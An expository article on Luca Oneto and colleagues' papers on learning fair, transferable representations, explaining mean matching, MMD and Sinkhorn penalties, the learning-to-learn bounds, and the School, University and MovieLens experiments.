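# Luca Oneto's work on fair and transferable representation learning with guarantees

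## The problem, the three papers and the method

Luca Oneto, born in 1986, is a full professor of computer engineering at the University of Genoa who works mainly on statistical learning theory and trustworthy AI, according to *Luca Oneto*, a profile by the Italian research laboratory sAIfer Lab. In 2019 and 2020, he and his co-authors wrote three linked papers on algorithmic fairness, the study of how to keep machine learning models from treating groups of people differently.

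Most fair machine learning methods make one model fair for one task. Some adjust a model after training, some add a fairness condition to the training itself, and some alter the data beforehand. But people often reuse a network that someone else has trained, keeping its inner layers fixed and training only the last layer for their own task. The resulting model may be unfair even if the original was fair.

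A model can be split into a representation $h$, which is a function that turns the raw inputs about a person into $r$ new numbers, and a smaller model $g$ that turns those numbers into a prediction. The whole model is then $f(x) = g(h(x))$. In a neural network, $h$ is the hidden layers and $g$ is the last layer. Suppose $h$ produces two numbers, and only the first has the same distribution among men and women. A last layer that uses only the first number gives a fair model. But if someone reuses $h$ for another task and the new last layer uses the second number, the new model will be unfair even though $h$ has not changed. Researchers call this discriminatory transfer, or negative legacy.

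The three papers are about learning a representation that avoids it. Oneto wrote the first, *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations*, with Michele Donini, Andreas Maurer and Massimiliano Pontil, and they posted it as a preprint in June 2019. The same four published an extended version, *Learning Fair and Transferable Representations with Theoretical Guarantees*, at an IEEE conference on data science and advanced analytics in October 2020. Giulia Luise and Carlo Ciliberto joined them on the best known of the three, *Exploiting MMD and Sinkhorn Divergences for Fair and Transferable Representation Learning*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2020, one of the main machine-learning conferences. All three use multitask learning, which means training on many tasks at once with a shared component. A task is one prediction problem with its own data, such as predicting exam scores in one school. Here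 the shared component is $h$, and each task $t$ has its own last layer $g_t$.

### Why a fair representation makes every model on it fair

The sensitive attribute $S$ is the group label that decisions should not depend on. It takes two values in these papers, and in all their experiments it is gender. Demographic parity requires a model's outputs to have the same distribution in both groups: if 30% of the men get a yes, so do 30% of the women. In the NeurIPS paper Oneto and colleagues impose this one step earlier, on the representation. For every task and every measurable set $C$ of possible representations, they ask that

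$$\Pr\big(h(X)\in C \mid S=1\big)=\Pr\big(h(X)\in C \mid S=2\big).$$

A last layer $g$ gives a person a score above a pass mark exactly when $h(x)$ lies in the set $C$ of representations that $g$ maps above that mark. The equation gives $C$ the same probability in both groups, so both groups pass at the same rate. The same argument works for any other set of outputs and for any $g$, whether linear or deep, whoever trained it and for whatever purpose. Pontil (2019) gives the argument in a few lines of a slide in *Recent Results on Algorithmic Fairness and Meta-Learning*. It requires $g$ to get all its information through $h$. If the designers want the model to use gender, they append it to $x$ so that it also passes through $h$.

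The equation also contains no $y$, the quantity to be predicted. This is specific to demographic parity. Equal opportunity, a rival definition that Pontil also lists, compares the groups only among people whose true label is positive, so the requirement changes when the label does. Demographic parity of a representation depends only on how the inputs are distributed in each group, so a representation that has it for one prediction problem has it for any other about the same people. In the reviews that NeurIPS (2020) published alongside the paper, one reviewer called this "a pretty important point" and complained that the submission never mentioned it.

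A mapping can still fail when the people change. Boys and girls may differ in one way at one school and in another way at the next, so a mapping that evens out the first difference may leave the second. The method trains on many tasks because a representation that evens out the groups in a hundred schools is more likely to do so in the next school than a representation fitted to one. The theorems make this precise for schools drawn at random from a common source.

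Nobody can impose the equation exactly, because it must hold for every set $C$ and the data are finite. Each paper replaces it with a weaker requirement, and the papers differ mainly in which requirement they use.

### Matching the means

All models in the 2019 preprint are linear. The model for task $t$ has a weight vector $w_t$, with one entry for each of the $d$ inputs, and predicts $\langle w_t, x\rangle$. The $T$ weight vectors form the columns of a $d \times T$ matrix, which the method requires to be a product $AB$, where $A$ is $d \times r$ and $B$ is $r \times T$. Thus $w_t = A b_t$, where $b_t$ is column $t$ of $B$. All tasks share $A$, which gives the representation $h(x) = A^\top x$. If $r$ is small, the matrix has low rank and all tasks use the same few linear combinations of the inputs.

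For the fairness condition, let $c_t$ be the average input of group 1 in task $t$ minus the average input of group 2. The training problem is then

$$\min_{A,B}\ \frac{1}{Tm}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(y_{t,i}-\langle b_t, A^\top x_{t,i}\rangle\big)^2+\frac{\lambda}{2}\big(\|A\|_F^2+\|B\|_F^2\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad A^\top c_t=0\ \text{ for every } t.$$

The first term is the average squared error over $T$ tasks with $m$ examples each. The second term keeps the weights small ($\|\cdot\|_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries). The constraint makes the two groups' average representations equal in every training task. This also carries over to the predictions in a weaker form, because the groups' average predictions differ by $\langle b_t, A^\top c_t\rangle$, which is zero for any $b_t$.

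The problem is difficult to solve for $A$ and $B$ together but easy for either one with the other fixed, so the preprint's algorithm alternates between them. With $A$ fixed, the tasks separate, and each is a ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights) on the transformed inputs. With $B$ fixed, the problem is least squares in $A$ with linear constraints.

Each training task $t$ requires the columns of $A$ to be perpendicular to $c_t$. With enough tasks, the $c_t$ may span the whole input space, which leaves only $A=0$ and makes prediction impossible. This could happen with data like the London school records in the experiments, which have 139 schools and 22 inputs. For such cases, Oneto and his coauthors require only that the average of $\|A^\top c_t\|^2$ over the tasks stay below a small number, instead of being zero.

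The IEEE version keeps this method, but in an appendix Oneto and colleagues give an example in which it fails, with a parameter $t$ between 0 and 1/2. When $t=0.1$, the model's score in group 1 is $-1$ with probability 0.1 and $1/9$ with probability 0.9. In group 2 the score is $+1$ with probability 0.1 and $-1/9$ with probability 0.9. The average score in both groups is 0, so the constraint holds. But if a positive score means acceptance, the model accepts 90% of group 1 and 10% of group 2.

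The two groups' distributions are mirror images, differing only in which side the long tail is on. Their variances are already equal, so matching variances as well would not help.

The same appendix gives a way to detect such cases. It defines $\Delta$ by averaging $\operatorname{sign}(f(x)) - f(x)$ within each group, taking the absolute value of each average, and then taking the mean of the two. The gap in acceptance rates is then at most the gap in average scores plus $\Delta$. In the example, $\Delta$ is 0.8, equal to the actual gap. (The appendix gives 1, the limit as $t$ goes to 0.) According to the appendix, $\Delta$ has usually been below 0.05 on real data. The studies cited for this are earlier work by members of the same team on other fair-learning methods, so the figure is encouraging but does not come from the shared representations themselves.

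### Maximum mean discrepancy

The NeurIPS paper compares whole distributions, and it does so with two different distances. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) still compares averages, but it first sends each point through a feature map $\Psi$ into a much larger space. It starts from a kernel $K(x,y)$, a function that scores how similar two points are and that equals the inner product of $\Psi(x)$ and $\Psi(y)$. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

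$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{X\sim P}\Psi(X)-\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}\Psi(Y)\,\big\|^2 .$$

(The published paper has a misprint here. It takes both averages over $Q$, which would make the distance zero for any pair of distributions. Two of the three reviewers had pointed it out.) There is no need to compute $\Psi$, because the square expands into kernel values alone, as Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show:

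$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q)=\mathbb{E}\,K(X,X')+\mathbb{E}\,K(Y,Y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,K(X,Y),$$

where $X'$ and $Y'$ are independent copies of $X$ and $Y$. In words: the average similarity of two members of group 1, plus the same for group 2, minus twice the average similarity of a member of one group to a member of the other. If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal and the result is zero.

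The differences MMD can detect depend on the kernel. With the linear kernel $K(x,y)=\langle x,y\rangle$, the feature map is the identity and MMD is the distance between the two means. Mean matching is therefore a special case of MMD matching, and the NeurIPS experiments include it as such. A kernel built from polynomials of degree two detects only differences in means and variances, so it too would give zero on the two-point example. A Gaussian kernel, $K(x,y)=\exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, gives zero only when the two distributions are identical. Such kernels are called characteristic. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) lists the Gaussian kernel among them and gives linear kernels as an example of kernels that are not characteristic.

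On the two-point example, the Gaussian kernel barely detects the difference between the groups. With width $\sigma=1$, the average similarity is 0.917 within each group and 0.913 between them, which gives an MMD² of about 0.0085 on a scale that runs up to 2. The value is small because most of the probability is at $1/9$ in one group and $-1/9$ in the other, and a kernel of width 1 barely distinguishes those points. With $\sigma=0.1$, the MMD² is about 1.5. A characteristic kernel therefore guarantees that the distance is not zero, but not that it is large enough for an optimiser to act on, even when the acceptance rates are 90% and 10%, as they are here.

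In training, the distance has to come from samples. For $n_1$ points $x_i$ from one group and $n_2$ points $z_j$ from the other, the NeurIPS paper uses the estimator

$$\frac{1}{n_1(n_1-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}K(x_i,x_j)+\frac{1}{n_2(n_2-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}K(z_i,z_j)-\frac{2}{n_1n_2}\sum_{i,j}K(x_i,z_j).$$

The first two sums leave out the pairs $i=j$. A point is perfectly similar to itself, so counting those pairs would make each group look more tightly packed than it is. With 50 people per group, including them would add about 0.003 to the 0.0085 above. Leaving them out makes the estimator unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. However, as Gretton and colleagues note, the estimate can then be slightly negative, even though a true squared distance is never negative.

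### Sinkhorn divergence

The second distance comes from optimal transport, which asks how cheaply one could move the probability in $P$ so as to turn it into $Q$. A transport plan $\pi$ specifies how much goes from each place $x$ to each place $y$. The version with entropic regularisation is

$$\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\min_{\pi}\int \|x-y\|^2\,d\pi(x,y)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,|\,P\otimes Q),$$

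where the minimum runs over all plans that start from $P$ and end at $Q$. The integral is the cost of the plan, the amount moved times the squared distance. The second term measures how far the plan departs from the most indifferent one, $P\otimes Q$, which spreads every point's probability over the whole of $Q$ regardless of distance. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the plan blurrier, and also makes it much faster to compute.

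With $\varepsilon=0$, the two-point example can be solved by hand. The optimal plan moves 0.8 of the probability from $1/9$ to $-1/9$, 0.1 from $-1$ to $-1/9$, and 0.1 from $1/9$ to $1$. The objective value is $16/81$, or about 0.2.

Blurring has a side effect: the cost of moving a distribution onto itself is no longer zero. Feydy, Séjourné and colleagues (2018), in *Interpolating between Optimal Transport and MMD using Sinkhorn Divergences*, show what happens if one ignores this and fits one distribution to another by minimising $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$. The fitted distribution comes out shrunken, and for very large $\varepsilon$ it collapses to a single point. As a fairness penalty, $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ would charge even for two groups that already match, and squeezing everyone's representation together would lower the charge. The Sinkhorn divergence subtracts the two self-costs:

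$$S_\varepsilon(P,Q)=\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,Q)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(P,P)-\tfrac12\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon(Q,Q).$$

Feydy and colleagues proved that for distributions on a bounded region this is never negative, and that it is zero only if $P=Q$.

MMD with a Gaussian kernel already has that property, but a second distance is useful because the two behave differently when the distributions are far from equal. If one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, the square root of the unblurred transport cost is exactly the length of the shift. MMD tracks the shift less closely, and Feydy and colleagues observed that its gradients can fade near the edges of the data, where a training algorithm still needs a direction to move in.

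The amount of smoothing, $\varepsilon$, matters as much here as the kernel width does for MMD. Feydy and colleagues give the limit of $S_\varepsilon$ as $\varepsilon$ grows, and for the squared-distance cost in the NeurIPS paper that limit is the squared distance between the two means. On the two-point example, the divergence falls from about 0.2 with no smoothing to 0 in the limit. MMD with a very wide Gaussian kernel has the same weakness, so both distances can come close to mean matching if they are set badly. The NeurIPS paper gives neither a kernel width nor an $\varepsilon$, though it lists the values tried for its other settings.

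### The training objective

The NeurIPS paper puts these pieces into a small neural network with one hidden layer. The representation is $h(x)=\sigma(Wx)$, where $W$ is an $r\times d$ matrix and $\sigma$ now stands for an activation function, such as the sigmoid, applied to each of the $r$ entries. Task $t$ has a linear output $\langle v_t, h(x)\rangle$ with its own weight vector $v_t$. Write $V$ for the matrix with columns $v_1,\dots,v_T$, and $x_t$ and $z_t$ for the inputs of group 1 and group 2 in task $t$. Training minimises

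$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell\big(y_{t,i},\langle v_t,\sigma(Wx_{t,i})\rangle\big)+\gamma\, d\big(\sigma(Wx_t),\sigma(Wz_t)\big)\Big\}+\lambda\big(\|W\|_F^2+\|V\|_F^2\big)$$

over $W$ and $V$ by gradient descent.

The first term is the prediction loss $\ell$, for instance the squared error, over all $m$ examples of a task. It depends on both the shared $W$ and the task's own $v_t$, and it keeps the representation useful. Without it, a constant $h$ would be a perfect solution, because it maps both groups to the same point.

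The second term is the fairness penalty, where $d$ is either the MMD² estimator or the Sinkhorn divergence between the two groups' representations, and $\gamma$ sets the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. The preprint used a hard constraint instead. A penalty is less strict, and because it is averaged over tasks, one task can remain quite unfair if the others compensate. The formula also sums the prediction loss over examples without dividing by $m$, while $d$ does not grow with the sample, so the same $\gamma$ gives fairness less weight when each task has more data. The penalty involves only $W$, so no term in the objective requires the last layers to be fair.

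The last term penalises large weights. Such penalties are usually there to prevent overfitting, but this one also discourages solutions that lower $d$ without treating people any differently. Suppose the activation is linear, and $W$ is scaled down towards zero while every $v_t$ is scaled up by the same factor. The two groups' representations move closer together and $d$ goes to zero, so the model appears fair, but its predictions haven't changed. The penalty on $V$ discourages this because it grows as the $v_t$ are scaled up.

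When a new task arrives, its owner freezes $W$, passes the new inputs through $\sigma(Wx)$, and trains a single new vector $v$ on the result with an ordinary loss that has no fairness term. Unless the model takes the sensitive attribute as an input, the owner does not need to know who belongs to which group. This is convenient where collecting such data is difficult or unlawful, but without group labels the owner cannot check whether the new model is fair. Any fairness in the new model has to come from $W$, and therefore depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones.

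## What the theorems prove about fairness on new tasks

The theorems assume that new tasks resemble the training tasks in that all are drawn from the same probability distribution over tasks, called the environment $\rho$. This assumption is usual in learning-to-learn, the theory of how well something learned from sampled tasks works on further tasks. The $T$ training tasks and the new task are drawn independently, and each training task has its own random sample of people.

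After one NeurIPS reviewer called the multitask setting "fictitious", Oneto and his coauthors gave the reviewers an example. Each task is a hospital in some country, where a model predicts whether an emergency patient needs a hospital bed. The environment is a probability distribution over the country's hospitals, perhaps giving larger ones more weight. The sensitive attribute is race, and the other inputs might be body temperature and how often the patient coughs. If a representation is nearly fair on the records of the training hospitals, the theorems limit how unfair it can be on average over all hospitals in the country, including for patients who aren't in the records. The reviewer appreciated the explanation and hoped to see it in a later version, but it isn't in the published paper.

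### Error and mean difference in the 2019 preprint

The preprint's theorem covers the linear method with mean matching. It assumes that every input vector has length 1, that the outputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and that $A$ has Frobenius norm 1. As before, $c_t$ is the difference between the two groups' average inputs in training task $t$, and $c$ is the same difference in a sample from a new task. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data, Oneto and colleagues prove that

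$$\mathbb{E}\,\|A^\top c\|^2-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T\|A^\top c_t\|^2\;\le\;\frac{96\ln(8r^2/\delta)}{T}+6\sqrt{\frac{\|\hat\Sigma\|_\infty\ln(8r^2/\delta)}{T}} .$$

In this theorem $r$ is the smaller of $d$ and $T$. The matrix $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $c_tc_t^\top$ over the training tasks, and $\|\hat\Sigma\|_\infty$ is its largest eigenvalue, which is small if the groups' average inputs were already close.

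To prove this, let $\Sigma$ be the average of $cc^\top$ over the whole environment. Because $A$ has norm 1, the left side can't exceed the largest eigenvalue (in absolute value) of $\Sigma-\hat\Sigma$. A known inequality on how fast an average of $T$ random matrices converges to its expectation then bounds this eigenvalue. The bound holds for every $A$ at once, so it also holds for an $A$ that an algorithm has fitted to the training tasks.

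The same theorem bounds accuracy. The owner of a new task runs ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ on $m$ transformed examples, and the expected error exceeds the average training error by at most

$$\frac{\sqrt\kappa}{\lambda}\Big(\frac{4}{\sqrt m}+14\sqrt{\frac{\ln(mT)}{T}}\Big)+\frac{24}{\lambda m}\sqrt{\frac{\ln(8mT/\delta)}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{T}} ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the largest eigenvalue of the average of $xx^\top$ over all training inputs. It is about $1/d$ if the data spread evenly over $d$ directions, which makes the bound tighter than an earlier one of Maurer's on which it builds. The part with $4/\sqrt m$ does not shrink as $T$ grows. A new hospital has to fit its own last layer, and records from other hospitals cannot make up for having few patients of its own. The fairness bound has no such term, because the new hospital has nothing left to learn about fairness.

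For the London school data, with 22 inputs and 139 schools, both bounds are too large to be informative. At $\delta=0.05$, the term $96\ln(8r^2/\delta)/T$ alone is about 7.8, while $\|A^\top c\|^2$ can never exceed 4, because $c$ is a difference between two vectors of length at most 1. The first term does not depend on the data, so it stays at 7.8 even if the groups have the same average inputs in every school. Reducing it to 4 would require 270 schools, and reducing it to 0.05 would require about 21,600. The accuracy bound depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda=1$, 110 pupils per school and inputs spread as evenly as possible, it is about 1.2, which is higher than the maximum error of 1 for a model that always predicts zero.

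### The NeurIPS bound

The NeurIPS paper bounds only unfairness, but it does so for nonlinear representations and for MMD. For fairness, a task is just a pair of distributions $(P,Q)$, the inputs of group 1 and those of group 2. Write $h_\#P$ for the distribution of $h(X)$ when $X$ comes from $P$, and let $d$ be MMD², with the unbiased estimator on the training samples. Corollary 2 of Oneto and colleagues is for representations $h(x)=\sigma(Wx)$ with $\|W\|_F\le1$ and inputs of length at most $B$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

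$$\mathbb{E}_{(P,Q)\sim\rho}\,d(h_\#P,h_\#Q)-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T d\big(h(x_t),h(z_t)\big)\;\le\;C_1L_\sigma B\sqrt{\frac rT}+C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{T}} .$$

Here $L_\sigma$ is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. The paper describes $C_1$ and $C_2$ only as small numerical constants.

The corollary follows from Theorem 1, which allows any class of representations and has a measure of the class's richness in place of $\sqrt{r/T}$. To prove the theorem, Oneto and colleagues split the left side in two by inserting an intermediate quantity, the average value of the *estimate* on a new task with $n$ people per group.

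One part is the difference between the true MMD² on new tasks and the average estimate of it. That is the estimator's bias, and for the unbiased estimator it is zero. (The version that counts each point's similarity to itself would add a term of order $1/n$.)

The other part is the difference between the average estimate over the environment and the average over the $T$ training tasks. For a fixed $h$ this would be ordinary sampling error, but training picks $h$ after looking at the data, so the bound has to hold for all $h$ in the class at once. The standard tool is the Rademacher average. To compute it, one attaches a random sign to every number that $h$ produces on the training data, adds them up, and finds the largest total that any $h$ in the class can reach. The Rademacher average is the mean of that maximum over all choices of signs. It is large for a class rich enough to fit noise.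 For the one-layer class it is of order $L_\sigma B\sqrt{rnT}$.

The last step is to get from the numbers $h$ produces to the MMD² estimate. If all the points in a task's sample move by a total Euclidean distance $s$, the estimate changes by at most $8L_Ks/\sqrt n$, where $L_K$ is the Lipschitz constant of the kernel. Multiplying the pieces gives

$$\frac1T\cdot\frac{8L_K}{\sqrt n}\cdot L_\sigma B\sqrt{rnT}=8L_KL_\sigma B\sqrt{\frac rT},$$

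and $n$ has cancelled. Recording more patients at each hospital does not improve the bound, and only more hospitals do. This makes sense, because even perfect knowledge of ten hospitals is only ten observations of the environment. The cancellation works in the other direction too: small samples do no harm, since their errors average out across tasks.

### Putting numbers in

With $C_1$, $L_\sigma$ and $B$ set to 1, the term $\sqrt{r/T}$ is about 0.40 for the school data with $r=22$. MMD² with a Gaussian kernel never exceeds 2, so a term of this size still rules out some values. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 8,800 schools.

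Setting the constants to 1 understates the bound, however. The proof has a factor of 2 in the Rademacher step and the factor $8L_K$ above, and for a Gaussian kernel of width 1, $L_K$ is about 0.61. That makes $C_1$ at least 9.7 and the bound about 3.9, which is above the maximum of 2. The experiments also scaled each input to unit variance. A vector of 22 such inputs has an average squared length of 22, so $B$ is at least 4.7 instead of 1. $r$ may also differ from 22, because the search over settings ran from a sixteenth of the number of inputs to 1,024 times that number.

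Bounds of this type are usually loose because they have to hold for every environment and every representation in the class. (Certificates for a single trained representation don't have to cover the whole class.) So with 139 tasks, a bound of 3.9 is not evidence that the representation is either fair or unfair. The theorem does establish how quickly unfairness on new tasks approaches the measured unfairness on training tasks as $T$ grows. Four times as many tasks halve the gap.

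Oneto and colleagues argue that this compares well with learning a representation separately for each new task, where the gap would be of order $\sqrt{r/n}$, because $T$ may be much larger than $n$ in practice. In the school data $T$ is somewhat larger. The average school has about 110 pupils, so $n$ is about 55 if half are girls, and the comparison is 0.40 for the shared representation against 0.63 for separate ones. (The theorem assumes samples of equal size from both groups, but some of the schools are single-sex.) The University of Genoa data have 10 tasks, the first-semester exams, and 5,000 students. If half are women and everyone has a record for every exam, $n$ is 2,500, and the shared representation's bound is about 16 times worse. It may be worse still, because if the same students sat all ten exams, the ten tasks have the same pair $(P,Q)$ and amount to one draw from the environment.

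### What the average leaves open

The theorems bound an average over tasks, but patients are affected by fairness at their own hospital. Markov's inequality gives a weak bound for single tasks, since a nonnegative quantity with average $a$ exceeds $k$ with probability at most $a/k$. If the average MMD² over hospitals is at most 0.05, at most half of the hospitals exceed 0.1, and at most one in ten exceeds 0.5. With an average of 0.40, the inequality allows 80% of hospitals to exceed 0.5. The theorems don't identify which hospitals these are, and they could be the ones with the most unusual patients.

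The other condition is that new tasks come from the same environment as the training tasks. The London records are from 1985 to 1987, so at best the guarantee covers schools like those in those years, not London schools today or schools in Genoa. The guarantee also fails if the training tasks are not a random sample, for instance because only well-run hospitals volunteered their data. More training tasks of the same kind would not help, because the measured average would converge to the average for the wrong environment.

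### From representations to decisions

The theorems can only show that the two groups' representations have nearly the same distribution, and it takes another argument to show that the outputs are close as well. Lemma 3 of Oneto and colleagues supplies one for linear last layers. Let $K$ be the kernel on representations, $G$ a kernel on outputs, and $\bar P$, $\bar Q$ the two groups' distributions of representations. For every weight vector $v$,

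$$\mathrm{MMD}_G(v_\#\bar P,v_\#\bar Q)\;\le\;\sup_{\|g\|_G\le1}\big\|g(\langle v,\cdot\rangle)\big\|_K\;\mathrm{MMD}_K(\bar P,\bar Q).$$

Every kernel has an associated space of functions, and MMD is the largest difference between the two groups' averages of any function of norm 1 in that space. The supremum measures how large such functions of the output can be in $K$'s space when they are treated as functions of the representation. Oneto and colleagues point out that the lemma is useful only if this supremum is finite.

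With linear kernels at both levels, the factor is $\|v\|$. With a Gaussian $K$, the kernel used in the experiments, the factor is infinite when there are two or more features. Functions in a Gaussian kernel's space fade to zero far from the origin in every direction. But $g(\langle v,\cdot\rangle)$ depends only on the component along $v$, so it stays constant in all perpendicular directions and cannot belong to the space. Restricting to a bounded region, such as the cube that contains all sigmoid outputs, does not help, because functions in this space are so smooth that their values on any small region determine them everywhere. With a Gaussian $K$, therefore, the lemma gives no rate at which fairness carries over to the outputs.

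A small MMD between the groups' scores does not guarantee similar acceptance rates in yes-or-no decisions. Acceptance depends on a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark, and a smooth kernel's space contains no functions that jump. In the earlier two-point example, the acceptance rates are 90% and 10%, but MMD² at width 1 is only 0.0085. With $r=22$ and all constants set to 1, $\sqrt{r/T}$ falls below that value only after about 300,000 tasks. For mean matching, Oneto and colleagues convert results about average scores into results about acceptance rates by adding the correction $\Delta$, but calculating $\Delta$ for a new task requires its group labels.

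### Sinkhorn divergence

Theorem 1 covers only MMD, although the paper's experiments also use Sinkhorn divergence. Oneto and colleagues write that extending the proof to Sinkhorn divergence would require formulas for the bias and Lipschitz constant of the estimate. Later work has supplied much of this.

The bias has to be small, but not necessarily zero as it is for MMD. In *On the sample complexity of entropic optimal transport* (2022), Rigollet and Stromme proved that the estimate of $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ from $n$ points per group has a bias of order $1/n$ if the distributions are bounded. A weaker bound was already available in 2020, because the bias cannot exceed the average error, which earlier results put at order $1/\sqrt n$, according to Rigollet and Stromme. One of those results comes from *Sample Complexity of Sinkhorn divergences* (2018), which the NeurIPS paper cites.

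The problem with these bounds is their constants, which in Rigollet and Stromme's bound typically grow exponentially as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. The sharpest so far are in *Finite-sample bounds for regularized optimal transport* by González-Sanz, Nutz and Stromme (2026). For data that fill $r$ dimensions, its bias bounds are of order $\varepsilon^{-r/2}/\sqrt n$ (strictly, with an exponent slightly larger than $r/2$) and, under stronger assumptions on the distributions, $\varepsilon^{-(4r+2)}/n$. With $r=22$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factors multiplying $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n$ are about $10^{11}$ and $10^{90}$. A larger $\varepsilon$ avoids such large factors but pushes the divergence towards plain mean matching.

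These bounds also assume two independent samples, whereas the self-costs in the Sinkhorn divergence compare a sample with itself. *An improved central limit theorem and fast convergence rates for entropic transportation* (2022) gives convergence rates for the whole divergence, but these rates are for two samples from the same distribution, which corresponds to a representation that is already fair.

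The Lipschitz constant is less of a problem. *Quantitative Stability of Regularized Optimal Transport and Convergence of Sinkhorn's Algorithm* (Eckstein and Nutz, 2021) proves that when the two distributions move, $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ changes by at most a constant times the Wasserstein distance they have moved. The Wasserstein distance is the square root of the unblurred transport cost. For squared-distance cost, the constant depends only on how far the data lie from the origin. If the $n$ points of a sample move by a total Euclidean distance $s$, the Wasserstein distance between the old sample and the new one is at most $s/\sqrt n$. The estimate of $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ and the self-costs therefore have Lipschitz constants of order $1/\sqrt n$, whatever $\varepsilon$ is. This is the same order as for MMD, so $n$ cancels in the same way.

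A Sinkhorn version of Theorem 1 for bounded representations would thus have the same $\sqrt{r/T}$ term plus a bias term. This bias would shrink as the sample sizes grow, but bounding it still requires an argument for the self-costs, and it could be very large when $\varepsilon$ is small.

Transport simplifies the step from representations to outputs. If a last layer stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, it multiplies $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ by at most $\max(L^2,1)$, with no condition on a kernel. For a linear layer, $L=\|v\|$. This bound does not carry over directly to the divergence, because the divergence subtracts $\mathrm{OT}_\varepsilon$ terms between each distribution and itself, and those terms may shrink as well.

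### Accuracy when the labels change

The NeurIPS theorem involves only the inputs, so it does not cover changes in how labels depend on them, as when two hospitals see the same kinds of patients but admit them by different criteria. Reviewer 1 considered this the NeurIPS paper's main weakness. The reviewer wrote that such shifts are central to transfer learning and affect accuracy, even though they leave demographic parity unchanged. Yet the paper had no result on accuracy in new tasks. After reading the authors' reply, the reviewer still called this "a large hole" and left the score at 6. The meta-review also suggested adding such results, possibly in later work, and asked for a clearer distinction between shifts in the inputs and shifts in how labels depend on them.

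Oneto and his coauthors had replied that the method allows such shifts as long as one representation can serve all the tasks, and that the prediction loss in the training objective steers training toward such a representation. They added that standard learning-to-learn bounds then limit the error on new tasks in terms of the average training error. The published paper makes the same point in two sentences, citing an earlier theorem by Maurer, Pontil and a coauthor for networks with one hidden layer.

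The reply is correct but incomplete. Those bounds hold for every representation in the class, including the fair ones, and the 2019 preprint had already proved such a bound for linear representations. A task in that theorem includes its labels, so the environment can contain hospitals with different admission criteria. If the criteria differ too much for one small set of features to predict well in all of them, the training error and the bound will both be high.

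None of this shows how much accuracy is lost by enforcing fairness on a new task, which the reviewer had also asked about. The authors replied that a larger $\gamma$ raises the training error, which raises the bound on error for new tasks. The size of the increase depends on the data. Like the fairness bound, the accuracy bound holds only on average. If one hospital's admissions depend on a symptom that was irrelevant at the training hospitals, the representation may have discarded that symptom, and a last layer trained on the remaining features cannot recover it.

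## What the experiments measured

Oneto and his coauthors measured how much accuracy is lost by making a representation fair and how much unfairness remains on a new task, both of which depend on the data. They used the same three datasets in all three papers, with gender as the sensitive attribute.

### The datasets

The School dataset contains the exam records of 15,362 pupils at 139 secondary schools in inner London. Each school is a task. Four of the eight original inputs describe the pupil: exam year, gender, ethnic group and ability band (one of three, assigned at age 11). The other four describe the school: the share of pupils eligible for free meals, the share in the top ability band, the religious denomination, and whether the school is mixed or single-sex. Turning the categories into yes-or-no variables gives 22 inputs.

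The records come from the Inner London Education Authority. *Differential School Effectiveness*, by Nuttall, Goldstein and colleagues, analysed the authority's data for the same years. After adjusting for ability band, ethnic group and type of school, they found that girls scored 2.5 points higher than boys, on a scale where a top grade in one subject is worth 7. Enforcing demographic parity is therefore likely to reduce accuracy somewhat on these records.

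The University data cover 5,000 students who enrolled at the University of Genoa in 2017–2018, with 35 attributes such as ethnicity, gender, financial status and previous schooling. The tasks in the NeurIPS paper are to predict grades in the ten first-semester exams. Oneto, Donini and Pontil had already used these data in *General Fair Empirical Risk Minimization* for a single task, predicting each student's average grade.

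MovieLens 100k has 100,000 ratings, from 1 to 5, that 943 users gave to 1,682 movies. Oneto and colleagues describe the tasks as predicting "the preference of a user over the movies" and mention each movie's genre and year of release as additional features.

### Training, testing and tuning

To test a method on a new task, Oneto and his coauthors leave out one task at random and train the representation on all the others. They freeze the representation, fit a last layer on 70% of the data from the task they left out, and measure error and unfairness on the remaining 30%. They repeat each experiment 30 times. They also test on fresh data from the training tasks, and run all the experiments with and without gender as an input.

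Their measure of unfairness, here called the parity gap, is

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal Y|}\sum_{y\in\mathcal Y}\big|\Pr(f=y\mid S=1)-\Pr(f=y\mid S=2)\big| ,$$

where $\mathcal Y$ is the set of possible outputs. The sum is at most 2, so the parity gap is at most $2/|\mathcal Y|$. That is 1 for yes-or-no decisions and 0.4 for five movie ratings. The papers don't give the number of possible outputs for School or University, so parity gaps on different datasets are hard to compare.

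The meaning of the error figures is also uncertain. Oneto and colleagues call them percentages of misclassifications in the NeurIPS paper but "mean average precision error" in the preprint. They do not explain in either paper what counts as a misclassified exam score.

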